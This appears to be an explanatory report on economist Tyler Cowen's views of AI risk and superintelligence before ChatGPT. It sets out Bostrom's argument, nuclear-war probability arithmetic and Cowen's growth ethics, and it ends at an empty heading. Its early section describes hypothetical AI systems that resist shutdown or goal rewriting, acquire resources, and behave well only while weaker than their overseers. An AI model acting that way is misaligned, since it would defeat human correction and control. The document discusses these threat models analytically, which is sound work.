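# Tyler Cowen on AI Risk and Superintelligence Before ChatGPT, 2014 to 2022

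## Who Cowen is, what Bostrom argued, and what Cowen wrote about it

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University and co-author of the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Since 2023 he has publicly argued against people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe. He said much less on the subject between July 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of his few remarks from those years are only a sentence or two long, and other people's opinions, some of them published on his blog, are easily mistaken for his.

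According to his website, Cowen holds the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics and is chairman and general director of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at the same university. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and since 2015 he has run an interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler. His books include *Stubborn Attachments*, a defence of economic growth as a moral goal.

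Before 2014 Cowen was best known for arguing, in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), that American living standards had grown slowly since the early 1970s because the country had used up the easy gains from free land, the great inventions of the decades around 1900, and schooling bright people who had previously had none. The investor Peter Thiel agrees that progress slowed but disagrees about the cause. In the conversation that Comment published as *Hope in the Valley*, Thiel put Cowen on the "nature" side of the dispute, opposite the view that culture is to blame. In 2011 Cowen expected the slowdown to end, and he did not conclude that a sudden leap in machine intelligence was unlikely, though someone who thinks big inventions have become harder to find might be expected to.

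He turned to intelligent machines in *Average Is Over* (2013), which is mainly about their effect on work and wages and does not take up the question of machines escaping human control. He predicted that people whose skills complement the machines would prosper, while people who compete with them would see their pay stagnate or fall. His model was freestyle chess, in which a human player consults several chess programs. At the time, such a player could beat any one program playing alone. A blogger who went through the book for New Savanna (2022) found the chess material the most interesting part and disputed at length Cowen's "guesstimates" of what AI would be able to do in science. The last chapter, "A New Social Contract?", is about the politics of a more unequal country.

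### Bostrom's argument

*Superintelligence* came out on 3 July 2014, according to the entry *Superintelligence (book)* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and part of it gives priority to AI risk. Bostrom was writing about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilization's prospects. His argument has five steps, and a sceptic can reject any of them.

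Machines may come to match human ability and then pass it. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly all fields. He did not firmly predict when one would exist. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reports the results of a 2014 survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. On average, the researchers expected a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, a 90 percent chance by 2075, and a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. Alexander cautions that researchers who take the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply.

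The rise may also be fast. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would therefore surpass them at designing its successor. Bostrom expressed the idea as a ratio. If I is the intelligence of the system, then

dI/dt = O / R

where O is the skilled effort going into improving the system and R, which he named recalcitrance, is the difficulty of improving it further. While people do the design work, O grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, O rises with I. Suppose that O is simply proportional to I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. But if R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence climbs in a straight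 line. The case for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability as AI systems improve their own successors, thus depends heavily on how R behaves around the human level, and in 2014 nobody had measured it.

Bostrom next argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A machine might understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue a different goal that they had mistakenly built into it. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

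But most goals give a system reason to seek the same few means. A system whose goal is to make paperclips, prove theorems or keep an electricity grid in order will achieve more of it with money, computers and energy, and less if somebody switches the system off or rewrites its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point before Bostrom. A system needs only a goal and enough ability to plan to behave this way, not malice or consciousness.

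People must therefore solve the control problem beforehand. While a machine is weaker than its overseers, it has good reason to behave well whatever its goals, so good behaviour in testing proves little. Once it is stronger, nobody can correct it. The publisher's description of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) presents the task as engineering "initial conditions" that would make an intelligence explosion survivable, and names one human advantage, that "we get to make the first move."

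The speed of the rise matters most to this last step. If machines improve over decades, people can learn from their mistakes with weak systems. Bayesian Investor (2014), a review published the month the book appeared, asks for more analysis of whether one project could still take over after a slow rise. It also doubts that outsiders could keep watch on everyone capable of building such a machine, and gives the example of Tim Berners-Lee, who created a global hypertext system while the leading researchers in that field barely noticed him.

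### What Cowen wrote and asked, 2014 to 2019

In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* described the media as "buzzing" with Bostrom's book and with warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Academic reviewers treated the book with respect. Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, called it systematic and scholarly, and Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

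No known post by Cowen discusses the book or the warnings from Musk and Hawking. He may still have commented on them, since Marginal Revolution carries several posts a day, many of them a link and a line of comment, and a remark on Bostrom could easily go unnoticed. Most of what is known of his thinking about AI from these years comes from his podcast.

Cowen's first guest on Conversations with Tyler, in 2015, was Peter Thiel (*Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*). Cowen asked which breakthrough would end the stagnation and suggested artificial intelligence or biotech. Thiel replied that AI "feels slightly overhyped", and Cowen moved on to ask what number he should watch to know that the stagnation was over. Later Cowen read out an emailed question about what an educated man in his thirties should do if his labour adds nothing to output. Thiel told an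 audience member that he thought AI was further off than people supposed, and that self-driving cars might replace 1 percent of the workforce at most. Cowen treated AI as a possible source of growth, as one would expect given his book *The Great Stagnation*, and asked nothing about catastrophe or control.

In 2016 Cowen's George Mason colleague Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, about an economy run by software copies of human brains. The book's media page lists an item by Cowen on Marginal Revolution, but the listing doesn't show what he thought of the future Hanson described.

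The fullest evidence is Cowen's interview with the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, recorded on 29 April 2017 and published by Conversations with Tyler as *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). Kasparov had just written *Deep Thinking*, a book about his defeat by IBM's computer Deep Blue. He opened by disagreeing with Musk, Hawking and "other pessimists" who expected AI to take over the world. Cowen did not pursue this and asked instead what computer chess had taught people about their own mistakes.

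Cowen's questions about the wider effects of AI focused on its opacity. He said software would soon decide who gets a loan and who is diagnosed with schizophrenia, and asked how ordinary people would respond to being governed by processes "too smart for them to understand." He then asked what would happen legally if someone charged that a mortgage-lending algorithm discriminated against black applicants, and the court found at trial that no human being could understand the algorithm, much less judge it. Kasparov said that he did not know, and that new kinds of lawyers and experts would sort it out.

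Cowen pressed Kasparov harder on schools and wages. He pointed out that computer chess had improved faster than Kasparov expected, while the American high-school graduation rate had hardly changed since the late 1960s. He said that turning education around might take thirty or forty years and asked, "Should we be so optimistic?" He also had doubts about freestyle chess, the model for his 2013 book. Kasparov was certain that a good human operator with several programs would still beat the strongest program alone. Cowen asked whether that program was "really going to lose many games". By 2017, then, he was less sure than Kasparov that people would remain useful alongside machines.

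Near the end Kasparov said that those who predict an AI about to wipe out humanity do not know what they are talking about. Cowen answered, "It's more like a future of inscrutability and periodic surprises." This was a quip in a conversation about chess and should not be read as a considered position, though it fits his tendency to be struck more by how little people can foresee than by any one forecast. The words "more like" suggest that he accepted Kasparov's dismissal and was proposing a milder picture in place of extinction. Yet a future of machines that nobody understands, and that surprise people from time to time, is close to the condition that worried Bostrom, who would have asked how large the surprises could get. Cowen did not raise that question, and Kasparov went on to talk about how well doomsaying sells.

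He did not elaborate when he announced the episode either. Cowen (2017), in *My Conversation with Garry Kasparov*, quoted from the exchanges on Russia and computer chess, and strongly advised his readers to buy the book. In January 2019 he interviewed Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, before an audience in San Francisco. The summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019) lists "UBI and AGI" (universal basic income and artificial general intelligence) among the subjects. AGI usually means an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. The pairing hints that they discussed machines and livelihoods, but the summary does not indicate what Cowen thought of the danger.

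### Naam, Tabarrok and Sumner

In May 2015 Marginal Revolution published an argument against AI risk by the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, not by Cowen, titled *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Naam wrote that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced alarm but that none of them was an AI researcher, and he quoted several people who were. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". Michael Littman of Brown University worried about algorithmic traders and power grids but thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up and turn on people. Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu said that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to sentience. Naam himself argued that firms have little reason to build a sentient self-driving car,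 because nobody wants a car that has opinions or might ask for a raise.

Much of this criticism doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which needs a capable system with a goal. A system can have a goal without sentience, opinions or free will. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organization in Berkeley, kept a list of answers to such critics. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) filed his answer to Ng under "malevolence confusion" and his answer to Etzioni under "convergent instrumental goals", the point about resources and self-preservation.

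In reply, Alexander accused Naam of quoting the same few "cherry-picked" sceptics as every other article. He drew up a counter-list that included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander acknowledged that he had chosen his names as deliberately as Naam had. His better point was that both camps thought human-level AI was still far off in 2015 and that banning AI research would be foolish. Naam's post is not a reliable report of expert opinion, because it left out many prominent researchers who took the risk seriously. It is also weak evidence of Cowen's own views, since it was a guest post on his blog and he did not necessarily agree with it.

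Tabarrok's views also can't be assumed to be Cowen's, even though the two have long shared a blog. Muehlhauser's list includes a reply to "economist Alex Tabarrok", with the labels "Timelines, glide scenario". The first label refers to a dispute over when powerful AI will arrive. The second probably refers to the idea that machines will rise gradually enough for people to adjust. Both would be natural views for an economist, and Cowen may have shared them, but Tabarrok was the one who put them forward.

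In a third post, published on Econlib in March 2017, the economist Scott Sumner took the opposite view. He was writing about a Vox article that had asked 17 experts about the risks of AI. One of them, Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, had called scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid". Sumner disagreed, noting that many clever people were unworried but many others saw an existential threat. He knew from economics that such a split means nobody knows enough to say who is right. If that was equally true of AI, he was "very worried".

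Sumner ended the post with "HT: Tyler Cowen", a "hat tip" thanking Cowen for a link. The link was most likely the Vox article, but Sumner also discussed a cover story in *The Economist* on quantum computing and did not specify which of the two came from Cowen. If it was the Vox article, Cowen was reading about AI risk some six weeks before he spoke with Kasparov. The worry in the post is Sumner's, and it is unknown whether Cowen added any comment when he passed the link on.

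### The 2022 survey and the guesses about his silence

By 2022 some readers found it odd that Cowen had written so little about AI risk. That June a contributor asked *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* on LessWrong, the discussion site of the online "rationalist" movement, where much of the argument about AI risk took shape. The contributor sorted about twenty writers from Alexander's list of recommended blogs by their attitude to the statement "Misaligned AGI is among the most important existential risks to humanity". A misaligned AGI is one that pursues something other than what its makers or users intend.

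Six writers agreed with the statement, three partly disagreed, two rejected it outright, and eight had given no opinion. The remaining two, Cowen and the podcaster Julia Galef, were "explicitly ambivalent". Galef had explained that she found the general argument too abstract to grasp and every specific scenario too implausible. Cowen's classification was based on a single post from February 2022, in which he wrote that "Rogue AI", his label for an AI that escapes human control and does great harm, made his head hurt, and that nuclear war was by far the greater risk.

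The survey's author drew two explanations from that post for why Cowen wrote so little: he ranked the danger below nuclear war and so gave it less effort, and he found the subject unusually hard to think about. Both rest on Cowen's own words, and both could be true, since a writer may put aside a hard problem that he thinks is less urgent than another. Neither shows how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because a risk can be much smaller than that of nuclear war and still be large.

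A commenter suggested that Cowen may have been hiding his real view, that rogue AI was too unlikely to deserve any attention, and had mentioned his sore head only to be polite. Cowen himself likes "Straussian" readings, named after the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who held that some great writers hid their real views from ordinary readers. The survey's author found the commenter's suggestion plausible and offered a motive: many recipients of Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant programme, were effective altruists, and an open attack on AI risk might alienate them.

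The evidence that Cowen's mild words conceal strong disbelief is thin. He does look for hidden meanings in other people's work. In the 2015 interview he reminded Thiel of a question about the Straussian reading of Thiel's own book, and a little later wondered aloud whether there was "a kind of Straussian Christ". But this is weak evidence that he hid a meaning in his own writing, and almost any mild remark could be read as hiding strong disbelief. Cowen also gave avoidable offence in the February post by plainly telling people who regard AI as the leading danger of the century that another danger was far greater.

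Cowen seldom wrote about AI risk, but that is poor evidence that he rejected the argument, because people who accepted it wrote about it nearly as seldom. Of the writers in the survey who mentioned AI risk at all, most had done so in one or two posts out of hundreds. The main exception was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who mentioned it in 28 of 88 posts. The blogger behind Applied Divinity Studies explained in the comments that he thought AI risk was important but didn't write about it because he had nothing particularly smart to say. The same commenter who suspected Cowen of politeness also offered another explanation, that Cowen states strong positions on many subjects and rarely argues them out with anyone.

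In December 2022, just outside the period this report covers, Cowen made a relevant remark in a talk on effective altruism at the University of St Andrews. In an excerpt reprinted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023), he described the movement's worry about "some form of AGI that may pulp us into paperclips". He did not define AGI there. He said he was interested in how that worry had historically and sociologically become intertwined with the fight against malaria. The blogger concluded "color him skeptical", and Cowen's tone supports that reading. People who take a danger seriously seldom begin by asking what social history made others fear it. So the commenter may have been right that Cowen doubted the threat. But the talk is evidence against the commenter's other claim, that Cowen was too polite to show his doubt, because he was speaking about effective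 altruism and was flippant about one of its chief concerns.

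## Why he doubted AI forecasts and ranked nuclear war first

Cowen's fullest written statement on rogue AI from these years is *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?*, a Marginal Revolution post of a few hundred words. It appeared at the end of February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. A leader of effective altruism, whom Cowen did not name, had urged him over lunch to address the question, and he had planned to write at length. After Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert, Cowen decided that a short post might be more effective.

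Cowen thought the chance that anyone would use nuclear weapons at that moment was "pretty low", but above zero because of errors and misunderstandings. He asked readers to imagine such crises recurring for a few centuries as the number of nuclear powers grew. He also pointed out that a week earlier the conventional wisdom had been that Russia would not really invade.

Cowen linked to a long essay by Scott Alexander on rogue AI and explained why he would not discuss the subject further for now. He wrote that his head hurt because the topic was so complicated. He did not take any particular form of technological progress for granted, "not along any time frame", and he was warier still of "exotic" claims about the next few decades. He noted that for most of history economies had not grown, and sometimes they had shrunk. He asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned readers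 not to judge by those famous for getting some big things right.

Cowen ranked nuclear war far ahead of AI risk because states can already use nuclear weapons, which are destructive whether or not anyone "aligns" or trains them. He closed by asking how many public intellectuals had made it their main cause to ensure that nuclear states can tell an incoming rocket from a flock of birds, and guessed that none had.

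Most of these reasons are about whether anyone can know if or when powerful AI will arrive. Only the point that nuclear weapons already work compares the danger of AI with that of nuclear war. The closing question is about neglect, which matters for where people should put their effort but not for which danger is larger.

### What doubt about forecasts can support

The essay Cowen linked was most likely *Biological Anchors*, from Astral Codex Ten, the blog Alexander started after Slate Star Codex. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version on 24 February, a few days before Cowen wrote. The subject also fits his complaint, since the essay is about when human-level AI will arrive and hardly discusses how it might escape control.

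Alexander was explaining a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist foundation. Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, and used that to estimate how much it would take to train a machine of similar power. She then assumed that algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and looked for the year when somebody could afford the training. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

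The essay contains plenty of support for distrusting forecasts. Cotra's estimates of the computation needed spanned seventeen orders of magnitude, from 10^24 to 10^41 operations. Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, measures how fast ships are growing, and predicts spaceships for the year when ships reach the size of the moon. With a little fudging, this method gives 2052. Alexander also relayed the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the study of AI risk. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used much the same method as Cotra to predict human-level AI by 2010. It did not arrive by then, even though his forecast of the growth in computing power was almost exactly right.

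Cowen's point about past thinkers was already in the essay, with better examples than he gave. But Yudkowsky, who distrusted the forecast at least as much as Cowen did, thought AI would probably come sooner than Cotra said, because researchers might discover a way to build it with less computation. Alexander noted that the next method might instead need more. Distrust of a forecast is a reason to widen the range of dates at both ends, not to consider later dates likelier than earlier ones. It also has no bearing on how a powerful system would behave once it existed.

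Events have since favoured the early end of the range. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Cotra had expected effective computation, which is computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6 times a year. It grew 10.7 times, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. With the corrected figures, a later version of her model gives 2030. Cowen was right that the forecast was unreliable, but that was no reason for comfort, because its date now looks too late.

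He could reply that he never offered a probability. When Alexander criticized him in 2023 for arguing from uncertainty, Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023) that Alexander had not considered "Knightian uncertainty", the kind nobody can put odds on. But this defence undermines his ranking, because someone who can't put even rough odds on rogue AI can't justify calling nuclear war the greater risk by far.

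Cowen's doubts about AI forecasts lead to a low probability of catastrophe only if he starts from a low estimate. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, illustrated why the starting estimate matters so much for AI. He supposed that people who first hear of a danger give it a 10 percent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and that closer study would make them less worried in nine cases out of ten. They can study climate change closely because they have tested models and records of past warming, but for AI they have loose analogies and abstract arguments, so their worry stays near where it began. Garfinkel allowed that effective altruists may rank AI so high mainly because it is hard to analyse, but argued that doing so could still be rational. He also observed that some people seem to start near 50 percent, while others, including him, start low and need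 arguments to raise their estimate. Cowen's view that the subject is too complicated gives neither group a reason to change its estimate.

Cowen starts with a low probability mainly because most of human history passed without growth. That record shows that progress can fail to happen for a very long time, which fits his thesis about the recent slowdown, but it is poor evidence about a technology that is already advancing. One study that Cotra relied on found that the computation needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. In 1930 the atomic bomb was also an exotic claim about the next few decades, and someone reasoning from that long stagnation would have dismissed the weapon that Cowen ranks as the greatest risk.

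### GPT-3 and LaMDA

His columns on the AI of the day suggest that he expected much more progress than the February post implies. In a July 2020 column, *Artificial Intelligence Is the Hope 2020 Needs*, Cowen (2020) treated OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a contender for the most spectacular news of the year. He explained that it guesses what text should come next, and that this modest-sounding method was "surprisingly powerful" in a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He thought it could converse "at a conceptual level", translate, do some programming and help with medical diagnoses, and that it was generally good at common sense. He also thought it might outperform Google on many searches and generate "an entire ecosystem" of companies.

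He admitted that he was not a tech person and that GPT-3 answered many queries badly, so the praise for its common sense was probably generous. He showed good commercial instinct more than two years before ChatGPT. He excerpted the column on Marginal Revolution in *The case for GPT-3* (2020) and quoted it again there in *That was then, this is now* (2025).

The dangers he listed in 2020 were ugly responses to ethnic or racial words, surveillance of written text and transcribed conversations, and software that impersonates people over email. An AI takeover got one joking sentence, to the effect that the era in which "Skynet goes live" had not quite begun. (Skynet is the AI that destroys the world in the *Terminator* films.)

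In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Specialists were scornful. Fortune (2022) quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the claim "Nonsense on Stilts", and explained that LaMDA had learned from transcripts of human dialogue and so could imitate them. Cowen (2022), in *Artificial intelligence will tell us if it’s sentient*, noted that experts had not backed Lemoine and asked how anyone would recognize a sentient machine. He argued that fooling a person in conversation proves little, since film projectors fool people all the time. He thought sentience was probably a matter of degree. People drive to work with hardly any awareness, and after living with dogs for millennia they still disagree about how much sentience to credit them with. He foresaw an "Age of Oracles", in which many people would talk up the pronouncements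 of AI programs, whatever those programs really were.

Sentience is irrelevant to Bostrom's argument here, as it was in Naam's post, but the column also includes a forecast. Cowen wrote, in passing and without hedging, that in "a few decades" AI would write, speak and draw like a human or better. Less than four months earlier, he had declined to take any form of technological progress for granted on any time frame. Perhaps the column was less guarded than the February post. Or perhaps he expected very capable machines and doubted only that they would become dangerous. In that case, the February post leaves out his most important reason, because it doesn't argue that capable machines would be safe. His forecast, like Cotra's, was also too slow.

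### A small chance, year after year

He had fewer doubts about his own long-range forecast that a catastrophic war is coming. In *The Latest Bias to Worry About*, published a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, Cowen (2022) argued that people neglect nuclear weapons because nobody has used one in war since 1945. He called this a form of recency bias, which means giving too much weight to the recent past. He thought the broader lesson of history is that someone eventually uses any weapon that is available.

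He had already put the idea in terms of probability when the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Tyler Cowen* (2021), asked whether he was surprised that nuclear war had not happened yet. He was not, because it is very unlikely in any given year. But "if you just keep on running the clock", he said, it will happen, perhaps between Saudi Arabia and Turkey instead of the great powers, and perhaps with some other weapon. He gave civilization "700 or 800 years" at best and called that generous. He suggested modeling this as a Poisson process, in which wars occur at random at a steady average rate, however long the peace has lasted.

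The mathematics is simple. If the chance of a catastrophic war is p in every year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)^n

If the yearly risk p is 0.1 percent (an illustrative figure, not Cowen's), the chance of avoiding war for 700 years is 0.999^700, or about 50 percent. For 100,000 years it is about 4 in 10^44. A Poisson process has no latest possible date, so "at best" can't be a strict limit. Cowen presumably meant that war within 800 years is very likely. For a 95 percent chance of war in that time, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.37 percent.

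The result depends on a yearly risk that never falls towards zero. If the risk instead started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the risks of all future years would add up to only about 0.2, and the chance of avoiding nuclear war forever would be roughly 82 percent. Fridman raised a version of this objection, saying that people in repeated games learn and may get better at avoiding trouble the closer they come to it. Cowen agreed that cooperation is normal, even between enemies, but he worried about the outlier, another Hitler who has nuclear weapons and does not care about his own destruction. Fridman suggested that people evil enough to want mass destruction are seldom capable of causing it. Cowen accepted that this makes the event rare, and added that bureaucracies help because a purely evil person has trouble building the alliances needed to rise in one. He still found it easy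 to imagine an Osama bin Laden with nuclear or biological weapons 35 years on.

He also thought the risk might rise because weapons of mass destruction may get cheaper. He asked Fridman how many months would pass before somebody destroyed a city if anyone could do it by spending a million dollars and accepting a death sentence. If the illustrative yearly risk of 0.1 percent doubled every century, the chance of escape would drop to about half after 300 years instead of 700. This is a strong argument against complacency, but it depends on assuming centuries of progress in weapons, and Cowen would not assume progress in AI over any period. The argument also doesn't single out nuclear war, because any small yearly risk accumulates in the same way, including the risk of rogue AI. Fridman and Cowen mentioned AI only once in that exchange, as an example of a destructive technology that might be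 cheap.

### Whether civilization would recover

In *Tyler Cowen* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why Cowen did not give more weight to the possibility that humanity survives for a very long time. The question came from longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to effects on the far future. Some longtermists argue that because the future could last millions of years, even a small cut in existential risk outweighs almost anything else. Cowen answered that the yearly chance of a major war "adds up" and that humanity would not last another 100,000 years. If he is right, much less is at stake than these longtermists suppose.

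Patel replied that any chance sufficiently above zero might still be enough, given how much would depend on it. On Cowen's model, the chance is far too small for that. But someone who puts even a one-in-ten probability on the case in which the risk halves every century gets about an 8 percent chance of an indefinitely long future, which is high enough for Patel's argument. Cowen should allow for such a case, given his own distrust of long-range forecasts.

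Patel also objected that a nuclear war could hardly kill everyone. Cowen agreed, and had told Fridman that a catastrophe that did so would probably have to be something like an asteroid. He expected a nuclear war to leave a very small population with medieval living standards, feudal government and a great deal of violence. The survivors would be unable to build defences against the next asteroid and would be exposed to crop failures and climate change. When Patel pointed out that humanity had emerged from feudalism once, Cowen replied that this did not mean people would always rebuild. He said that humans had made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, and that nobody knows why. He added that the world had many semi-independent regions around 1500, and not many of them made much headway.

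The history of slow growth supports Cowen's argument better here than it did against AI, because survivors of a nuclear war might return to the conditions it describes. But they would know that industry is possible, which no medieval society did, though Cowen thought it "crazy wrong" to expect a copy of the Constitution to put people back on track in 400 years. He conceded that there are no good theories of recovery and that one should "never say never". That uncertainty is a reason not to count on recovery, but it does not support his stronger remark that a war would set humanity back "kind of forever".

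Cowen's ranking requires a permanent collapse through nuclear war to be much more likely than an AI catastrophe. Such a collapse would count as an existential catastrophe even if some people survived. The existence of nuclear weapons is not enough to show that the ranking is right. The risk from AI depends on the chance that someone builds a dangerously capable system, multiplied by the chance that it then does irreparable harm. Nuclear weapons have already been built, but the chance that they will do irreparable harm in any one year is small.

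The risks of nuclear war and AI can be close, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If the yearly risk of war is 0.1 percent, the risk between 2022 and 2100 is about 7.5 percent. If Cotra's chance of transformative AI by 2100 is halved to 40 percent, out of distrust for forecasts, and one such outcome in five ends in catastrophe, the risk from AI is 8 percent. That is slightly more than the risk of war, and some of those wars would not cause a permanent collapse. If only one outcome in a hundred ends in catastrophe, the AI risk is 0.4 percent, far below the risk of war, and Cowen's ranking is right. The share that ends in catastrophe depends on whether people could keep control of a very capable machine, which Cowen does not discuss in the February post.

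## Why he thought alignment work and regulation would achieve little

Later in 2022, Cowen told Patel that effective altruists could probably do almost nothing about the danger from AGI, whatever its size. He recommended economic growth and support for science instead. He had argued for growth at length in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), his main work of moral philosophy.

### Growth as a moral goal

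Most policies help some people and hurt others, and economists have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. In *The Case for the Longer Term*, a January 2019 summary of the book, Cowen avoided this problem by comparing societies far apart in wealth. Almost everyone would rather live in today's Denmark than in the Denmark of 1930, so a policy that makes a country much richer in the long run is good even if some people lose at first. Small differences in growth are enough if they last. If the United States had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, he wrote, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. He required that growth be sustainable and respect human rights, and he counted leisure and the environment as part of wealth.

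The argument also requires that future people matter as much as living ones. Economists often discount the future, treating a benefit as worth a few percent less for every year of delay. Cowen objected to this in a 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*. Wiblin was research director of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organization that gives career advice. Cowen told him that discounting can make a nickel today worth more than the existence of the world hundreds of years from now. He is right about the arithmetic, since a nickel growing at 7 percent a year becomes about 100 trillion dollars in 521 years, roughly the world's annual output. He would still discount a company's cash flows, but not people's well-being.

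Wiblin asked why Cowen, who cared so much about the future, concentrated on raising the growth rate instead of "making sure that that doesn't go to zero" by preventing extinction. Cowen replied that his standard was "sustainable" growth, which excludes growth that is about to end. He also thought that growth and stability usually go together, since a country that stays poor gets conquered and a stagnant United States would have less to spend on the science needed to stop an asteroid.

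He had worked on the book for about twenty years, and earlier versions had "much, much more on existential risk". He cut that material after the judge Richard Posner and others published books on the subject, but he never disavowed it. He agreed with most of what effective altruists had written about existential risk and thought only that people were underestimating growth. Wiblin replied that many people already have a financial reason to pursue growth, while few work on preventing nuclear war. Cowen said he would definitely recommend working on preventing nuclear war, but he did not know what most people could do about it, whereas most could do something for growth.

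Cowen's preference for growth depends on how long he expects civilization to last. In a seminar summarized in Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, he conceded that over extremely long periods existential risk would far outweigh growth. Suppose that wealth eventually levels off and that faster growth gets people to that level ten years sooner. If civilization lasts 800 years, those ten years are 1.25 percent of the future, and about as valuable as cutting the risk of extinction by 1.25 percentage points. If it could last a million years, a cut of a thousandth of a percentage point would be as valuable. His argument for growth therefore depends heavily on his belief that a catastrophic war will come within centuries.

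In Marginal Revolution's *The Moral Foundations of Progress* (2021), Cowen praised and quoted a review by Applied Divinity Studies that made the longtermist case against him. If there is a 99 percent chance that humanity lasts 1,000 years and a 1 percent chance that it lasts a million, the million-year case accounts for 91 percent of the expected years. Cowen distrusts such reasoning because it resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. But he had told Wiblin that his own book might be open to the same complaint if the chance of sustained growth is only about 1 percent.

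Growth and stability may also conflict in the case of AI. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023) summarized a talk in which the economist Chad Jones modelled a technology that raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. Suppose that each year of using AI adds g to growth and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should choose the number of years T that maximizes

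e^(−δT) × (u + gT)

where e^(−δT) is the chance of surviving and u is the value of life at today's consumption. The best choice is T = 1/δ − u/g, or no use at all if that comes out negative. Take g as 10 percent and u as 6, which means that doubling consumption makes life about 12 percent better. If δ is 1 percent, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, they should not use it at all. Cowen's standard permits either answer, so a follower of *Stubborn Attachments* still has to estimate the risk.

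### AI and genetic engineering in 2018

Cowen did not name AI as a danger, though Wiblin gave him several chances to. When Wiblin asked which technologies might change humanity's course as nuclear weapons had, Cowen named genetic engineering and drugs. When Wiblin asked whether this century might bring another breakthrough as dangerous as the bomb, Cowen worried most that equally destructive weapons would become cheap and portable. He almost certainly knew the argument about superintelligence, because he told Wiblin he was a big fan of Bostrom and praised the "engineering mentality" of Bostrom's work.

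He did say that AI might be part of the next big spurt of growth. He also called AI surveillance, such as software that recognizes faces or the way people walk, one of the two or three biggest issues facing the world. When Wiblin suggested that intelligent machines might one day settle other solar systems, Cowen replied that AI was becoming "very powerful cash registers", which were wonderful but not self-aware. He suspected that self-awareness might require biological materials. As he would with LaMDA four years later, he discussed sentience rather than control, and neither man mentioned alignment.

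His view of genetic engineering is closer to what one might have expected him to think about AI. He said most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried" about it. He thought it might matter more than nuclear weapons, and that such a large change called for more worry than cheering because civilization was doing fairly well by historical standards. He agreed that people should think about how to regulate it but doubted they would succeed, because parents would go abroad or use the black market, and the rules might sink to the level of the laxest country's.

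Wiblin replied that regulation need only make good uses a bit more likely and bad ones a bit less likely. Cowen answered, "Yeah, sure." So in 2018 he thought imperfect regulation of a dangerous technology could still do some good. He did not concede this about AI in 2022, although advanced AI is easier to regulate in one respect. Training the most capable models takes many specialized chips, while a couple who want an edited embryo need only one willing clinic.

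### The careless developer

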